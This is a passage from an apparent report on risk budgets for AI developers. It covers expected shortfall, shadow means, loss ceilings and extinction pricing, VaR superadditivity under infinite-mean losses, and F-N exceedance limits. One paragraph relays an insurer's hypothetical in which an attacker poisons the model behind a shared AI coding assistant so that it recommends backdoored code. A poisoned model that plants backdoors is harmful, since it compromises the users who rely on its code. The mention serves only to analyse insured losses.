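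A ceiling on losses fails to rescue the budget when tail indices differ, because the choice of ceiling can change which developer looks riskier. Suppose developer D causes one incident every year with a tail index of α = 0.9, while developer E has a one-in-ten chance of an incident each year with α = 0.6. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, D's ES is $494 billion and E's is $327 billion, so E looks safer. With a ceiling of $100 trillion, D's ES is about $1.7 trillion and E's is about $2.4 trillion, so E looks more dangerous.

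None of this is a problem when people know the ceiling or have agreed on it in advance. A contract can cap what an insurer pays. A legislature could count only the first $1 trillion of any loss, as long as some other rule covers the harm above that amount. The ES would then measure a well-defined quantity, and developers could not change it by arguing about where the tail ends.

### The shadow mean

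Ignoring the ceiling gives an infinite mean, and averaging the recorded losses gives a finite number that is usually too low. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a third approach. Let Y be a loss between a minimum L and a ceiling H. They replace each loss with

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

which has no upper limit. With L = $1 billion and H = $100 trillion, a loss of $1 trillion becomes $1.005 trillion, one of $50 trillion becomes $69 trillion, and one of $99 trillion becomes about $460 trillion.

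The next step is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the large values of Z. Since the formula barely changes losses far below the ceiling, the estimated tail index is nearly the same as it would have been for the original data. The analyst then converts the fitted tail back into real losses,

Y = H − (H − L) × e^((L − Z)/H),

and averages them. Taleb and Cirillo call the result a "shadow" mean because it is not directly visible in the data. The same procedure gives VaR and ES.

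Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled every death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, which they also used as the ceiling. For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the shape parameter was about 1.59, or a tail index of 0.63. The average recorded toll was 17.7 million deaths, but the shadow mean was 36.9 million. The estimate of the shape parameter was stable, falling to 1 or below in under 0.5 per cent of 100,000 resamples of the data.

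Raising the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean by about 9 per cent, to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb reasonably treat this as a minor change, and say that their conclusions hold as long as the ceiling keeps the same order of magnitude. The ceiling on deaths will do so, because demographers know the world population to within a few per cent. But plausible ceilings on dollar losses from AI differ by factors of a hundred or more.

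The war data also come much closer to their ceiling than the cyber data do. China's Three Kingdoms war, the deadliest conflict relative to world population, killed about 19 per cent of the people then alive. The largest cyber loss that Peters and colleagues analysed was $5 billion, one 20,000th of a $100 trillion ceiling. A shadow mean of AI losses would be right only if the fitted curve held all the way from $5 billion to $100 trillion.

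Others have criticised the method even where the ceiling is well known. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applied it to pandemic deaths, again with the world population as the ceiling. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) responded by comparing the power law with a lognormal, which has a finite mean without any ceiling. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, calls the transformation "ad hoc and unphysical" and shows that other transformations are possible, though he admits they are just as arbitrary. He thinks the real problem is that there are far too few data in the part of the tail where the models differ, not that the mean doesn't exist. The same criticism applies even more strongly to AI incidents.

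Even an agreed ceiling leaves some room for disagreement, because an analyst can end a tail in several ways. Taleb and Cirillo describe three, which give these results for α = 0.74 and H = $100 trillion:

| What happens to losses above H in the model | 99% ES |
|---|---|
| They cannot occur, and their probability goes to smaller losses | $4.3 trillion |
| The curve bends smoothly so that it never passes H (the shadow method) | $5.5 trillion |
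| They count as exactly H | $6.2 trillion |

They write that the first approach gives a higher mean than their own, but it gives a lower one when the tail index is the same. The third approach suits an insurance contract, because the insurer pays the policy limit when a customer's loss exceeds it. It also suits a catastrophe that stops only when nothing is left to destroy. The first would suit a hazard for which a physical limit rules out the largest incidents.

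### Are infinite-mean models realistic?

Chen and Wang accept that there is only a finite amount of money in the world, but still defend infinite-mean models, mainly because these models often fit the data better. They cite estimated tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents, 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses.

An analyst can always add a bound on losses or replace the end of the tail with a lighter one. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections "may give varying or even misleading results". The results did vary in the worked example, where equally simple corrections gave an ES from $0.9 trillion to $12.5 trillion.

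The case against these models is that they are certainly wrong about the largest losses. Under these models, with α = 0.74 and a minimum loss of $1 billion, about seven incidents in a billion would cost more than 10^20 dollars, a million times the world's yearly output. No one believes this, and a regulator who refused to license a developer because of such losses would be relying on an absurd result.

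The infinite-mean model is a reasonable description of incidents below the ceiling, so a regulator may be able to use it to estimate the 99% VaR and how often losses exceed $10 billion. Capped losses can even behave like infinite-mean ones when an insurer pools them. But the model cannot supply an ES, because ES depends on the part of the curve above the ceiling, where the model is wrong. Adding a ceiling to the model gives a finite ES, but its value depends mostly on the ceiling chosen.

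### Whose losses have a ceiling?

An insurer knows its ceiling because each policy sets a limit. Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit. In the example, 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker poisons its underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so Gen Re considers its probability impossible to estimate. The insurer still knows that it would pay at most 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion.

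A contract can also lower the ceiling. If the insurer limits payments for shared software failures to $100,000 per policy, the same event costs at most $400 million, or about 267 per cent of the insurer's $150 million in annual premiums. Gen Re says that reinsurers often cap their own share of such losses at around 300 per cent of premium, so the insurer can choose a limit that keeps its losses within that cap. These ceilings are calculated by multiplying the number of policies by the limit on each. The count can be too low if customers depend on a shared provider that the insurer has not identified.

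An ES budget would work for this insurer even if the underlying losses had an infinite mean, because its ES for the event could never exceed $8 billion. But the limit does not reduce the harm. If each of the 4,000 customers lost $10 million, the total would be $40 billion and the insurer would pay a fifth of it.

Powers (2010), in *Infinite‐mean losses*, nevertheless concludes that policy limits cannot prevent infinite means. This cannot be true of a single payment with a fixed limit, since an insurer that never pays more than $2 million pays at most $2 million on average. But infinite means can survive policy limits in other ways. A limit c divides a loss X into two parts:

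X = (the smaller of X and c) + (the excess of X over c).

The first part has a finite mean, so if X has an infinite mean, the second part does too. The policyholder or someone else has to bear the second part.

The insurer's total payout can also have an infinite mean if each claim is capped but the number of claims is not. If an insurer pays up to $1 million per victim, and the number of victims per event has a tail index of 0.74 with no maximum, its average payment per event is infinite. This cannot happen in Gen Re's example, because the number of policies is fixed and each has its own limit. However, Taleb and Cirillo note that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and that each new one raises the most it could lose.

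A developer's losses have a less definite ceiling. Insurance may cover some of them, but Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not be enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company's prospectus as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

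These statements are weak evidence about the tail index. Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and losses can exceed what insurers are able to pay and still have a finite mean. The statements are better evidence that insurance does not set a ceiling on the harm. Some of the company's contracts don't set one either. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate another party without limit, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

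A developer's ability to pay ultimately limits its loss. Once a company has lost everything, the victims bear the rest of the harm, which Friedman (2025) calls the judgment-proof problem in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. He mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and doubts that any AI company could pay damages on that scale.

Suppose a developer has $1 trillion in assets and society's losses cannot exceed $100 trillion. In the worked example, the ES of what the developer pays is $882 billion, while the ES of the total harm is $6.2 trillion. The developer therefore bears about 14 per cent of the tail risk it creates.

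A regulator who budgeted for the developer's own losses would also reward companies for having less money to compensate victims. A start-up with only $10 billion in assets could cause the same harm, but the ES of what it pays would be $10 billion, so it would look almost 90 times safer.

Friedman proposes that when damages exceed what one frontier developer can pay, the others should pay the remainder, in proportion to their own riskiness. This would give developers more reason to monitor each other. If five developers each had $1 trillion, the ceiling on payments would rise to $5 trillion and the ES of payments to about $2.1 trillion. That is a third of the ES of the total harm, so victims would still bear two-thirds of the tail risk.

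If the budget is meant to protect everyone other than the developer, the relevant ceiling is the most that society could lose, which doesn't depend on contracts or company assets. It does depend on what the regulator decides to count. One candidate is the world's yearly output, a little over $100 trillion, but an incident could also destroy wealth from earlier years, reduce output for decades, or kill people.

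### Extinction

Human extinction is the hardest loss to count, and developers discuss it openly. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

With probabilities of that size, the ceiling would matter even more and the tail index of smaller incidents would hardly matter. If the chance of extinction in a given year were 1 per cent or more, extinction would fill the worst 1 per cent of cases and the 99% ES would equal the ceiling. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5 per cent a year, so extinction alone would make the ES at least half the ceiling.

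To put extinction in a dollar budget, the regulator needs a price for it, and that price can vary widely. When the judge Richard Posner considered the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, he valued a life at $50,000, far below the usual figures, because the disaster was so unlikely. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which analyzes how courts should treat this fear, objects that a life does not become less valuable when it is less likely to end, and uses $5 million instead. It also considers valuing each year of a person's life at $129,000 and multiplying by the number of years the Earth has left.

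The table applies these values to six billion people, the population that *The Black Hole Case* assumes, and uses each result as the ceiling in the worked example with α = 0.74. The last row assumes that the Earth has a billion years left.

| Value | Ceiling | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 per life | $300 trillion | $8.8 trillion |
| $5 million per life | $30,000 trillion | $32 trillion |
| $129,000 per person per year | about 8 × 10^23 dollars | $2,900 trillion |

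A hundredfold difference in the value assigned to a life changes the ES by a factor of less than four, which gives the budget some support. But counting future years as well makes the ES many times larger than the world's yearly output, so no developer could stay within any realistic dollar budget.

A regulator can avoid pricing lives by setting the budget in deaths. The ceiling is then about 8 billion, the number of people alive, provided she leaves out people not yet born. This makes the ES finite, but it can look surprisingly small. If a developer has a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one, its 99% ES is 800 deaths (8 billion ÷ 1 billion × 100). Another developer with a 1% yearly chance of killing 800 people, and which otherwise kills no one, has the same ES.

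Many people would consider the first risk worse. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines the safety case for a physics experiment, argues that the expected number of deaths understates how bad such a risk is when people are risk-averse about global catastrophes. If it would be unacceptable for the experiment to kill a given number of people for sure, a chance of global catastrophe with the same expected number of deaths is at least as unacceptable. By this reasoning, capping losses at the world population would make the ES computable but still too low.

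A deeper difficulty comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", in which an expected value becomes infinite even though no one can lose more than they have. Weitzman made the argument about climate change in 2009, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets it out. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's level equal to 1. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to a person whose consumption is C. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much at 1 per cent of today's consumption as it is at today's level, and 100 million times as much at 0.01 per cent.

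The amount people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future is then

E[M] = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy,

where y is the natural logarithm of C, f is its probability density, and β discounts the future. If people knew how uncertain y was, f might be a normal distribution, whose tails are thin enough for the integral to be finite. But they have to infer the uncertainty from a limited number of observations, and this gives f a power-law tail. More observations make the tail thinner without ever changing it into an exponential one.

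The integral then diverges. When consumption falls from 1 per cent of today's level to 0.01 per cent, y is twice as far from zero. If the density falls as the cube of that distance, it drops to an eighth of its previous value, while an extra unit of consumption becomes 10,000 times as valuable. Worse outcomes therefore contribute more and more to the total. Taken literally, this result implies that people should sacrifice almost everything today to secure a little more consumption after a catastrophe.

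Weitzman made E[M] finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some positive level D, which stands for death. D works like the ceiling H in the worked example, because E[M] is finite for every positive D but grows without limit as D approaches zero. Weitzman did not consider D completely arbitrary, because he related it to how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying.

The theorem weakens the argument that finite wealth guarantees a finite ES. The argument holds when losses are measured in dollars or deaths. But if the regulator measures harm as lost welfare, as many economists would recommend, a finite ES is guaranteed only if there is also a limit on how far welfare can fall.

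William Nordhaus and other economists replied that people would pay only a finite amount to avoid a catastrophe, and that this restores a finite answer. Someone who values their life at $5 million would pay about $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. If six billion people would each pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the total is $30 billion, which implies that avoiding certain extinction is worth $30,000 trillion.

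This reply is convincing on whether the expected harm is finite, but it is much less useful for estimating how large the harm is. People reveal their willingness to pay through choices about small risks to themselves, such as taking a more dangerous job for higher wages. Those choices do not show what they would pay to prevent human extinction, or what weight to give to people who would otherwise be born. A regulator who includes extinction in an ES budget has to decide both, and at a tail index of 0.74 her decision could change the budgeted quantity from $8.8 trillion to $2,900 trillion even if the probability of an incident stayed the same.

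## Can a limit on value at risk take its place?

A regulator can state the risk budget in value at risk (VaR) instead of expected shortfall (ES), because VaR is finite for every tail index. A 99% VaR limit of $100 billion means that the probability of a developer losing more than $100 billion in a year must be at most 1%. Such a limit works reasonably well for one developer, but badly when the regulator divides a total among developers whose losses have an infinite mean, because each can keep within its share while the industry's VaR exceeds the total.

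### One developer at a time

Mohammed (2025) points out in *VaR at Its Extremes* that VaR still ranks risks when ES is infinite. Take developers A and B again, with α = 0.9, where A has one incident a year and B has one every ten years. A's yearly 99% VaR is about $170 billion and B's is about $13 billion, so only B would meet the $100 billion limit. If A halved its incident rate, its VaR would fall to about $80 billion and it would also comply.

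The regulator can also check a VaR limit by counting breaches, the years in which the loss exceeds the limit. If the yearly chance of a breach is at most 1 per cent, the chance of two or more breaches in ten years is at most about 0.4 per cent, so two breaches would be strong evidence that the yearly chance is higher. The count can also provide evidence that a developer meets the limit, which no loss record can do for an ES limit without an assumption about the tail. For example, 299 years without a breach would show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 per cent, however heavy the tail.

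No developer will have a 299-year record. A bank can test a daily VaR on about 250 trading days a year, but a yearly limit provides only one observation a year. A regulator could pool the records of ten developers over 30 years, but only if their losses were independent and their systems stayed much the same, which is unlikely. The regulator could instead set the limit at the 90% level, where 29 clean years are enough, but the limit would then cover much less extreme losses.

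A VaR limit can also miss the worst risks. A developer with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing human extinction, and no other losses, has a 99% VaR of zero. This developer would breach a limit set at the 99.9% level, but confirming compliance with that limit would take 2,995 clean years.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose n developers have independent yearly losses with the same Pareto tail and smallest loss m. A very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, so the chance that the total exceeds x is about n × (m/x)^α. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives

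VaR of the total ≈ n^(1/α) × VaR of one developer.

The developers' separate VaRs add up to n times one developer's VaR. When α is below 1, n^(1/α) is larger than n, so the total VaR exceeds the sum of the developers' shares. The table shows the excess when every developer uses its whole share.

| Tail index α | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% below the sum | 68% below |
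| 1.2 | 11% below | 32% below |
| 1 | equal | equal |
| 0.9 | 8% above | 29% above |
| 0.74 | 28% above | 125% above |

These figures are limits as the VaR level approaches 100%. At the 99% level, the figures in the last row are about 29% and 129%. If α is 0.74, the index estimated for victims of cyber events, and the smallest loss is $1 billion, each developer has a 99% VaR of $504 billion. The VaRs of ten developers add up to about $5 trillion, but the VaR of their total loss is about $11.5 trillion.

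The regulator could allow for this by dividing the total by n^(1/α) instead of n. For ten developers and α = 0.74, each share would be a 22nd of the total rather than a tenth. But she would need to know α, which she could not estimate. If α were 0.6, the right divisor would be 46.

### Why pooling makes these losses worse

The problem is not confined to the far tail. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022), the authors compare a single Pareto loss X with a weighted average of independent losses that have the same distribution. They prove that if α is 1 or less,

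P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) ≥ P(X > x) for every x,

where the weights θ are non-negative and add up to 1. This relation is stochastic order, also called first-order stochastic dominance. The inequality is strict above the smallest loss as long as at least two weights are positive.

Suppose ten companies each face one such loss and agree to pay a tenth of everyone's. Each company then pays more often but less each time. A tenth of a loss exceeds x only when the loss exceeds 10x, which is 10^α times rarer than a loss above x. But any of the ten losses could be that large, so for large x, pooling multiplies a company's chance of paying more than x by about 10^(1−α). This makes such a payment ten times less likely at α = 2, but about 82 per cent more likely at α = 0.74.

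The proof is short for two losses with equal weights. Take α = 1 and a smallest loss of 1, so that a single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x. If either loss is at least 2x − 1, the average is at least x, because the other loss is at least 1. Each loss reaches 2x − 1 with probability 1/(2x − 1), and therefore

P(average ≥ x) ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

The ratio (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)² is greater than 1/x for every x above 1, because x(4x − 3) exceeds (2x − 1)² by x − 1. The result also holds for α below 1. Raising each loss to the power 1/α gives losses with that smaller α, and their average is at least as large as the original average raised to the same power.

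The theorem implies that the VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs at every level. It also covers catastrophes that happen only in some years, whether or not the losses share a trigger. If the losses have the same distribution and a finite mean, the dominance is impossible unless they are always equal.

Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, prove that the VaR result also holds when developers' independent Pareto losses have different tail indices, provided none is above 1. They also show that, for these losses, the risk of the total is at least the sum of the individual risks under any measure that depends only on probabilities, never rates a larger loss as safer, and is additive for losses that rise and fall together. A regulator who replaced VaR with another finite measure of this kind would have the same trouble dividing the limit.

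However, Mohammed proves that the effect occurs at every level only if at least two losses have an infinite mean. If only one of ten developers has a tail index below 1, that developer causes nearly all of the most extreme losses. At very high levels, the VaR of the total is then close to that developer's own VaR, and the ten shares together cover it.

### Does this mean that people should avoid pooling?

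Anyone who judges a loss only by the chance of exceeding some amount should prefer the single loss to the pool. The theorem does not imply the same preference for a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility, the usual model in economics. Such a person minds each extra dollar of loss at least as much as the one before, so their expected utility is minus infinity with or without pooling and cannot be used to rank the two.

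Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their result. The overtaking criterion is one way around it, and Chen and Wang show that it favours the single loss. Limited liability is another, because a company that can lose no more than its assets has a finite expected utility. Such a company would also prefer not to pool.

*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) questions the conclusion that diversification is harmful. People normally call a diversified portfolio safer because its result stays closer to the mean. When the mean loss is infinite, staying close to it is bad, so larger deviations are desirable. On this view, the theorem reflects a change in what "risk" means. That is a fair objection to a general claim about diversification, but it does not help a regulator who limits the chance of a large loss.

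Chen and Wang cite Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) for the finding that insurers facing heavy-tailed catastrophes may refuse to share risks, or may not offer insurance at all. According to *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (2025), work from 2011 suggested that diversifying infinite-mean risks can be bad for society as well as for financial firms.

In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model. Each participant starts with one loss and can pay others to take part of it. In equilibrium, participants may swap whole losses, but nobody shares one. Everyone can still gain if participants pay outsiders who have no such losses and tolerate risk better to take some of theirs.

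### Losses with a ceiling

Real losses have a ceiling, so their mean is finite and the theorem does not apply to them directly. But the same paper on risk exchange proves that if no loss can exceed H and n participants share losses equally, pooling still raises each participant's chance of paying more than any given amount up to H/n. The proof assumes that, before the cap, the losses have the same infinite-mean Pareto distribution and are either independent or negatively dependent in certain ways.

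In the worked example with ten developers, a ceiling of $100 trillion makes H/n equal to $10 trillion. A single loss has a 99.89% probability of staying below that amount, so the VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the shares at every level up to 99.89%. The 99% VaR of the total is still about $11.5 trillion, the same as without a ceiling.

With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the theorem covers only levels up to 96.7%, and at the 99% level the effect reverses. The ten separate VaRs add up to about $5 trillion, but the total has less than a 1% chance of reaching that amount, because at least five developers would have to cause very large losses in the same year. Mohammed proves that the effect must reverse at some level whenever losses have a ceiling, unless the losses always rise and fall together. An insurance pool can therefore work if its policy limits are low enough, even when the underlying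 losses have a very heavy tail.

### Other ways to divide the total

A regulator can divide a VaR budget safely if she divides the probability as well as the amount. Suppose she wants at most a 1 per cent chance that ten developers together cause more than $10 trillion of harm in a year. She can require each developer to keep its chance of causing more than $1 trillion below 0.1 per cent. If the total exceeds $10 trillion, at least one developer must have exceeded $1 trillion, and the chance of that is at most ten times 0.1 per cent, or 1 per cent.

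This rule needs no estimate of α, and it holds even if one flaw affects every developer. But it can be much stricter than necessary. If losses were independent and α were 0.74, developers who only just complied would together have about a 0.2 per cent chance of exceeding the total, rather than 1 per cent. The regulator would also have to verify a probability of one in a thousand for each developer, which it could not do from any realistic record of breaches.

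Alternatively, she could calculate the risk of the whole industry and then assign a part of it to each developer. The usual method for an ES budget is Euler allocation, which assigns each developer its average loss in the years when the industry's total is among the worst few per cent. In the list of twenty yearly losses used to introduce ES, the worst two years cost $60 million and $400 million, so the 90% ES is $230 million. Suppose one developer caused $50 million and $100 million of these losses, and another caused the remaining $10 million and $300 million. Their contributions are $75 million and $155 million, which add up to the ES.

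The method takes its name from Euler's theorem on functions that double when all their inputs double. Each contribution measures how quickly the total ES would rise if that developer's losses grew in proportion. When losses have an infinite mean, the total ES is infinite and cannot be divided. If two developers both have a tail index of 0.74, both contributions are infinite and each developer's share is undefined. Contributions calculated from past losses would be finite but would depend mainly on which developer happened to cause the largest incident.

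Euler allocation also works for VaR, where it does not need a finite mean. A developer's contribution is its average loss in years when the industry's total equals the VaR, so it cannot exceed the VaR. If A and B were the only developers, A's contribution would be about ten-elevenths of the VaR at high confidence levels, because one developer would almost always have caused nearly all of the loss, and A causes ten times as many incidents as B.

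But no real year will have total losses exactly equal to the VaR, so the regulator would need a joint model of all the developers' losses. A developer's contribution would also change when its competitors changed, so a developer could exceed its share without having done anything differently. The method is therefore better suited to dividing the cost of a compensation fund than to deciding who may operate.

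### Would fewer developers be safer?

These theorems compare two portfolios, which Vincent (2025) describes in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*. One holds a part of every loss, and the other puts everything on one loss chosen at random. Both use the same losses with the same probabilities. A merger of AI companies could change how often incidents happen and how much harm they do, so the theorems do not show that one AI developer is safer than ten.

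The table compares ten independent developers with one developer that has taken over all their customers. Each of the ten causes one loss a year, with α = 0.74 and a minimum of $1 billion. Every loss from the merged developer is ten times as large.

| Arrangement | 99% VaR of the yearly total |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, one loss each | $11.5 trillion |
| One developer, one loss every two years on average | $2.0 trillion |
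| One developer, one loss a year | $5.0 trillion |
| One developer, two losses a year | $13.0 trillion |

The merged developer looks safer only if it causes fewer than about 1.8 losses a year. It might cause fewer because it can fund more safety work and has no competitors to race against, or more if the lack of competition makes it careless or its systems become a more attractive target. The regulator cannot determine from the theorems which is more likely.

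Ten developers may also be less independent than they appear. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine what insurers say publicly about covering 55 kinds of AI threat. They conclude that the one truly new problem for insurers is dependence on a few foundation models (large models on which many companies build their products). They found no public insurance product covering losses that accumulate across insurers from one shared failure.

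The effect of a shared failure on VaR depends on the tail index, α. Yuen, Stoev and Cooley (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk*, derive the possible range of VaR in the far tail. If ten equal losses always happen together, the VaR of the total is ten times that of one loss. If they are independent, it is 10^(1/α) times as large. That factor is about 3 at α = 2, which makes independence much better than a shared failure, but about 22 at α = 0.74, which makes independence worse.

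This is not a reason for a regulator to encourage shared models, because the calculation assumes that each developer's own losses stay the same, and a shared model can bring failures that a developer would otherwise have avoided. If sharing made each developer's losses more than about 1.8 times as frequent, the advantage at α = 0.74 would disappear. Having some shared failures also does not necessarily make a VaR budget divisible again. Mohammed gives examples in which one catastrophe can hit every part of a portfolio and the VaR of the total still exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs.

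## Which other limits stay defined, and what do they miss?

A value-at-risk (VaR) limit sets a single point on the loss distribution, such as a 1 per cent yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion. Regulators of chemical plants and dams often set many such points at once. A regulator could also keep expected shortfall (ES) but count each loss only up to a stated amount, use a median or a logarithm in place of the average, or estimate the damage from named disasters. All of these measures stay finite when the tail index α is 1 or less, but they differ greatly in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes.

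### Limits on the exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows how often losses above each size occur. When the loss is a number of deaths, engineers call it an F-N curve, for frequency and number. They judge a plant by whether its curve stays below a limit line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the general form of the line, written here with s for its steepness:

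yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ C/n^s.

C is the highest permitted frequency of fatal accidents of any size. On logarithmic axes, the line is straight with slope −s. The rule doesn't use an average, so it works for every tail index.

The Dutch line for chemical plants and similar sites has C = 0.001 and a slope of −2. Dutch authorities use it as a reference rather than a strict limit. They have to give reasons for accepting a plant, whether it is above or below the line.

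Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates such sites, gives only one point in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001): accidents that kill 50 or more people are intolerable if they happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, draws a line through that point with an assumed slope of −1, so C is 50/5,000, or 0.01.

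| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line, at most once in | British line, at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 50 or more | 2.5 million years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 billion years | 100,000 years |

The slope of the line corresponds to a tail index. If a plant's curve lay exactly on the British line, deaths per accident would have a tail index of 1. The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of the frequencies for every n:

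0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ 0.01 × (ln N + 0.58),

where N is the largest possible number of deaths. This comes to 0.075 deaths a year if the line ends at 1,000 deaths and 0.23 if it ends at 8 billion. Without an end, the sum grows without limit. On the Dutch line the sum is 0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 0.00165 however far the line extends.

HSE's withdrawn guidance puts the British boundary at a "potential loss of life" of 75,000. This matches the figure of 0.075 deaths per year if HSE counts deaths per million years and ends the line at 1,000 deaths.

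A line of slope −1 must also end at some loss size, because an endless line would forbid any developer with a tail index below 1 from operating, just as an ES budget would. Suppose a regulator lets an AI developer cause losses above x billion dollars at most 0.1/x times a year. The developer has one incident every 100 years, with a smallest loss of $1 billion and α = 0.74, the index estimated for victims of cyber events. The curve showing how often its losses exceed each size stays below the line up to about $7 trillion and then crosses it. Rarer incidents would move the crossing further out but never remove it, because the curve falls more slowly than the line. With a slope of −2, an endless line would exclude every tail index below 2, including those of the Chinese storms and US tornadoes.

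If the line ends at $100 trillion, this developer complies if its incidents are no more frequent than one in 200 years. If the line ends at $1,000 trillion, they must be no more frequent than one in about 360 years. The end point therefore matters nearly as much as the ceiling did for ES.

A regulator can avoid most of this by setting frequency limits at only a few levels of severity. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to show that reactor core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million. Nobody has to extend a line beyond the large-release threshold, but the two limits treat all large releases alike, whatever their size.

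Exceedance limits have an advantage over VaR when the regulator divides them among developers, because frequencies can be added. If each of ten developers keeps its frequency of incidents above every loss size below a tenth of the industry limit, the industry stays below the full limit at every size, whatever the tail index and even if the developers' incidents aren't independent. But if one flaw hits several developers at once, the regulator has to count the combined loss as one incident and decide whose share it counts against. The limit also applies to single incidents, not to the total loss for a year.

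*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that such lines lead to inconsistent and sometimes unreasonable judgments. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems, one that kills 10 people once in ten years and another that kills 100 people once in a hundred years. Each just meets a limit of 1/n, but when they are judged together against a limit of 2/n, they use only 55 per cent of what the line permits. A company that owned both could let the 10-death accidents become almost twice as frequent and still pass the joint test.

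In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj gives an example in which the British line leads to an unreasonable verdict. A plant whose only possible accident lies on the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, while a plant that touches the line at every accident size has 0.075. Both are just acceptable, although the second is 7.5 times as deadly on average.

Both criticisms are sound, but the proposed remedy is of little use here. Evans and Verlander would minimise average harm, and HSE also came to prefer expected deaths in its guidance. Both measures are infinite when α is 1 or less. A different Dutch rule, proposed for national risks such as flooding, fails for a wider range of α. It limits the expected number of deaths plus three standard deviations, and the standard deviation is infinite for any α up to 2.

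There is also disagreement about how steep the line should be. TU Delft's textbook describes a slope of −2 as averse to risk, because accidents ten times as deadly have to be a hundred times as rare. Høj calculates that this amounts to giving each death in a 1,000-death accident 1,000 times the weight of a single death. At 7 million Swiss francs per life, one such accident would count as a loss of 7 trillion francs. Dutch practice isn't uniform, since *How safe is safe enough?* notes that cost-benefit analyses of the country's flood defences give every death equal weight.

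### Expected shortfall up to a ceiling, with a limit on exceeding it

A regulator who wants to keep ES can apply it to the part of the loss below a chosen amount H and control larger losses separately. Let L be the yearly dollar loss to everyone except the developer. The two conditions are

ES(99%) of the smaller of L and H ≤ B,

P(L > H) ≤ q.

The capped loss can't exceed H, so its ES is finite, and the probability is defined for any distribution. The regulator sets H as a matter of policy, without claiming that losses above it are impossible. She would be making that claim if she used a ceiling on losses to keep ES finite in an ordinary ES budget.

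Suppose H is $1 trillion, B is $200 billion and q is 1 in 2,000. A developer has a 10 per cent chance of one incident each year, again with a smallest loss of $1 billion and α = 0.74. Its 99% VaR is $22 billion, and its capped ES adds the average excess up to H:

22 + 100 × ∫ 0.1 × x^(−0.74) dx, with x running from 22 to 1,000.

This gives about $168 billion, which is within the budget. But the chance of a loss above $1 trillion is 0.1 × 1,000^(−0.74), or 1 in 1,660, so the developer fails the second condition. The table shows the effect of halving the chance of an incident.

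| | 10% chance of an incident | 5% chance of an incident | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped 99% ES | $168 billion | $91 billion | $200 billion |
| Chance of a loss above $1 trillion | 1 in 1,660 | 1 in 3,320 | 1 in 2,000 |

The developer now meets both conditions, whereas its uncapped ES would be infinite before and after.

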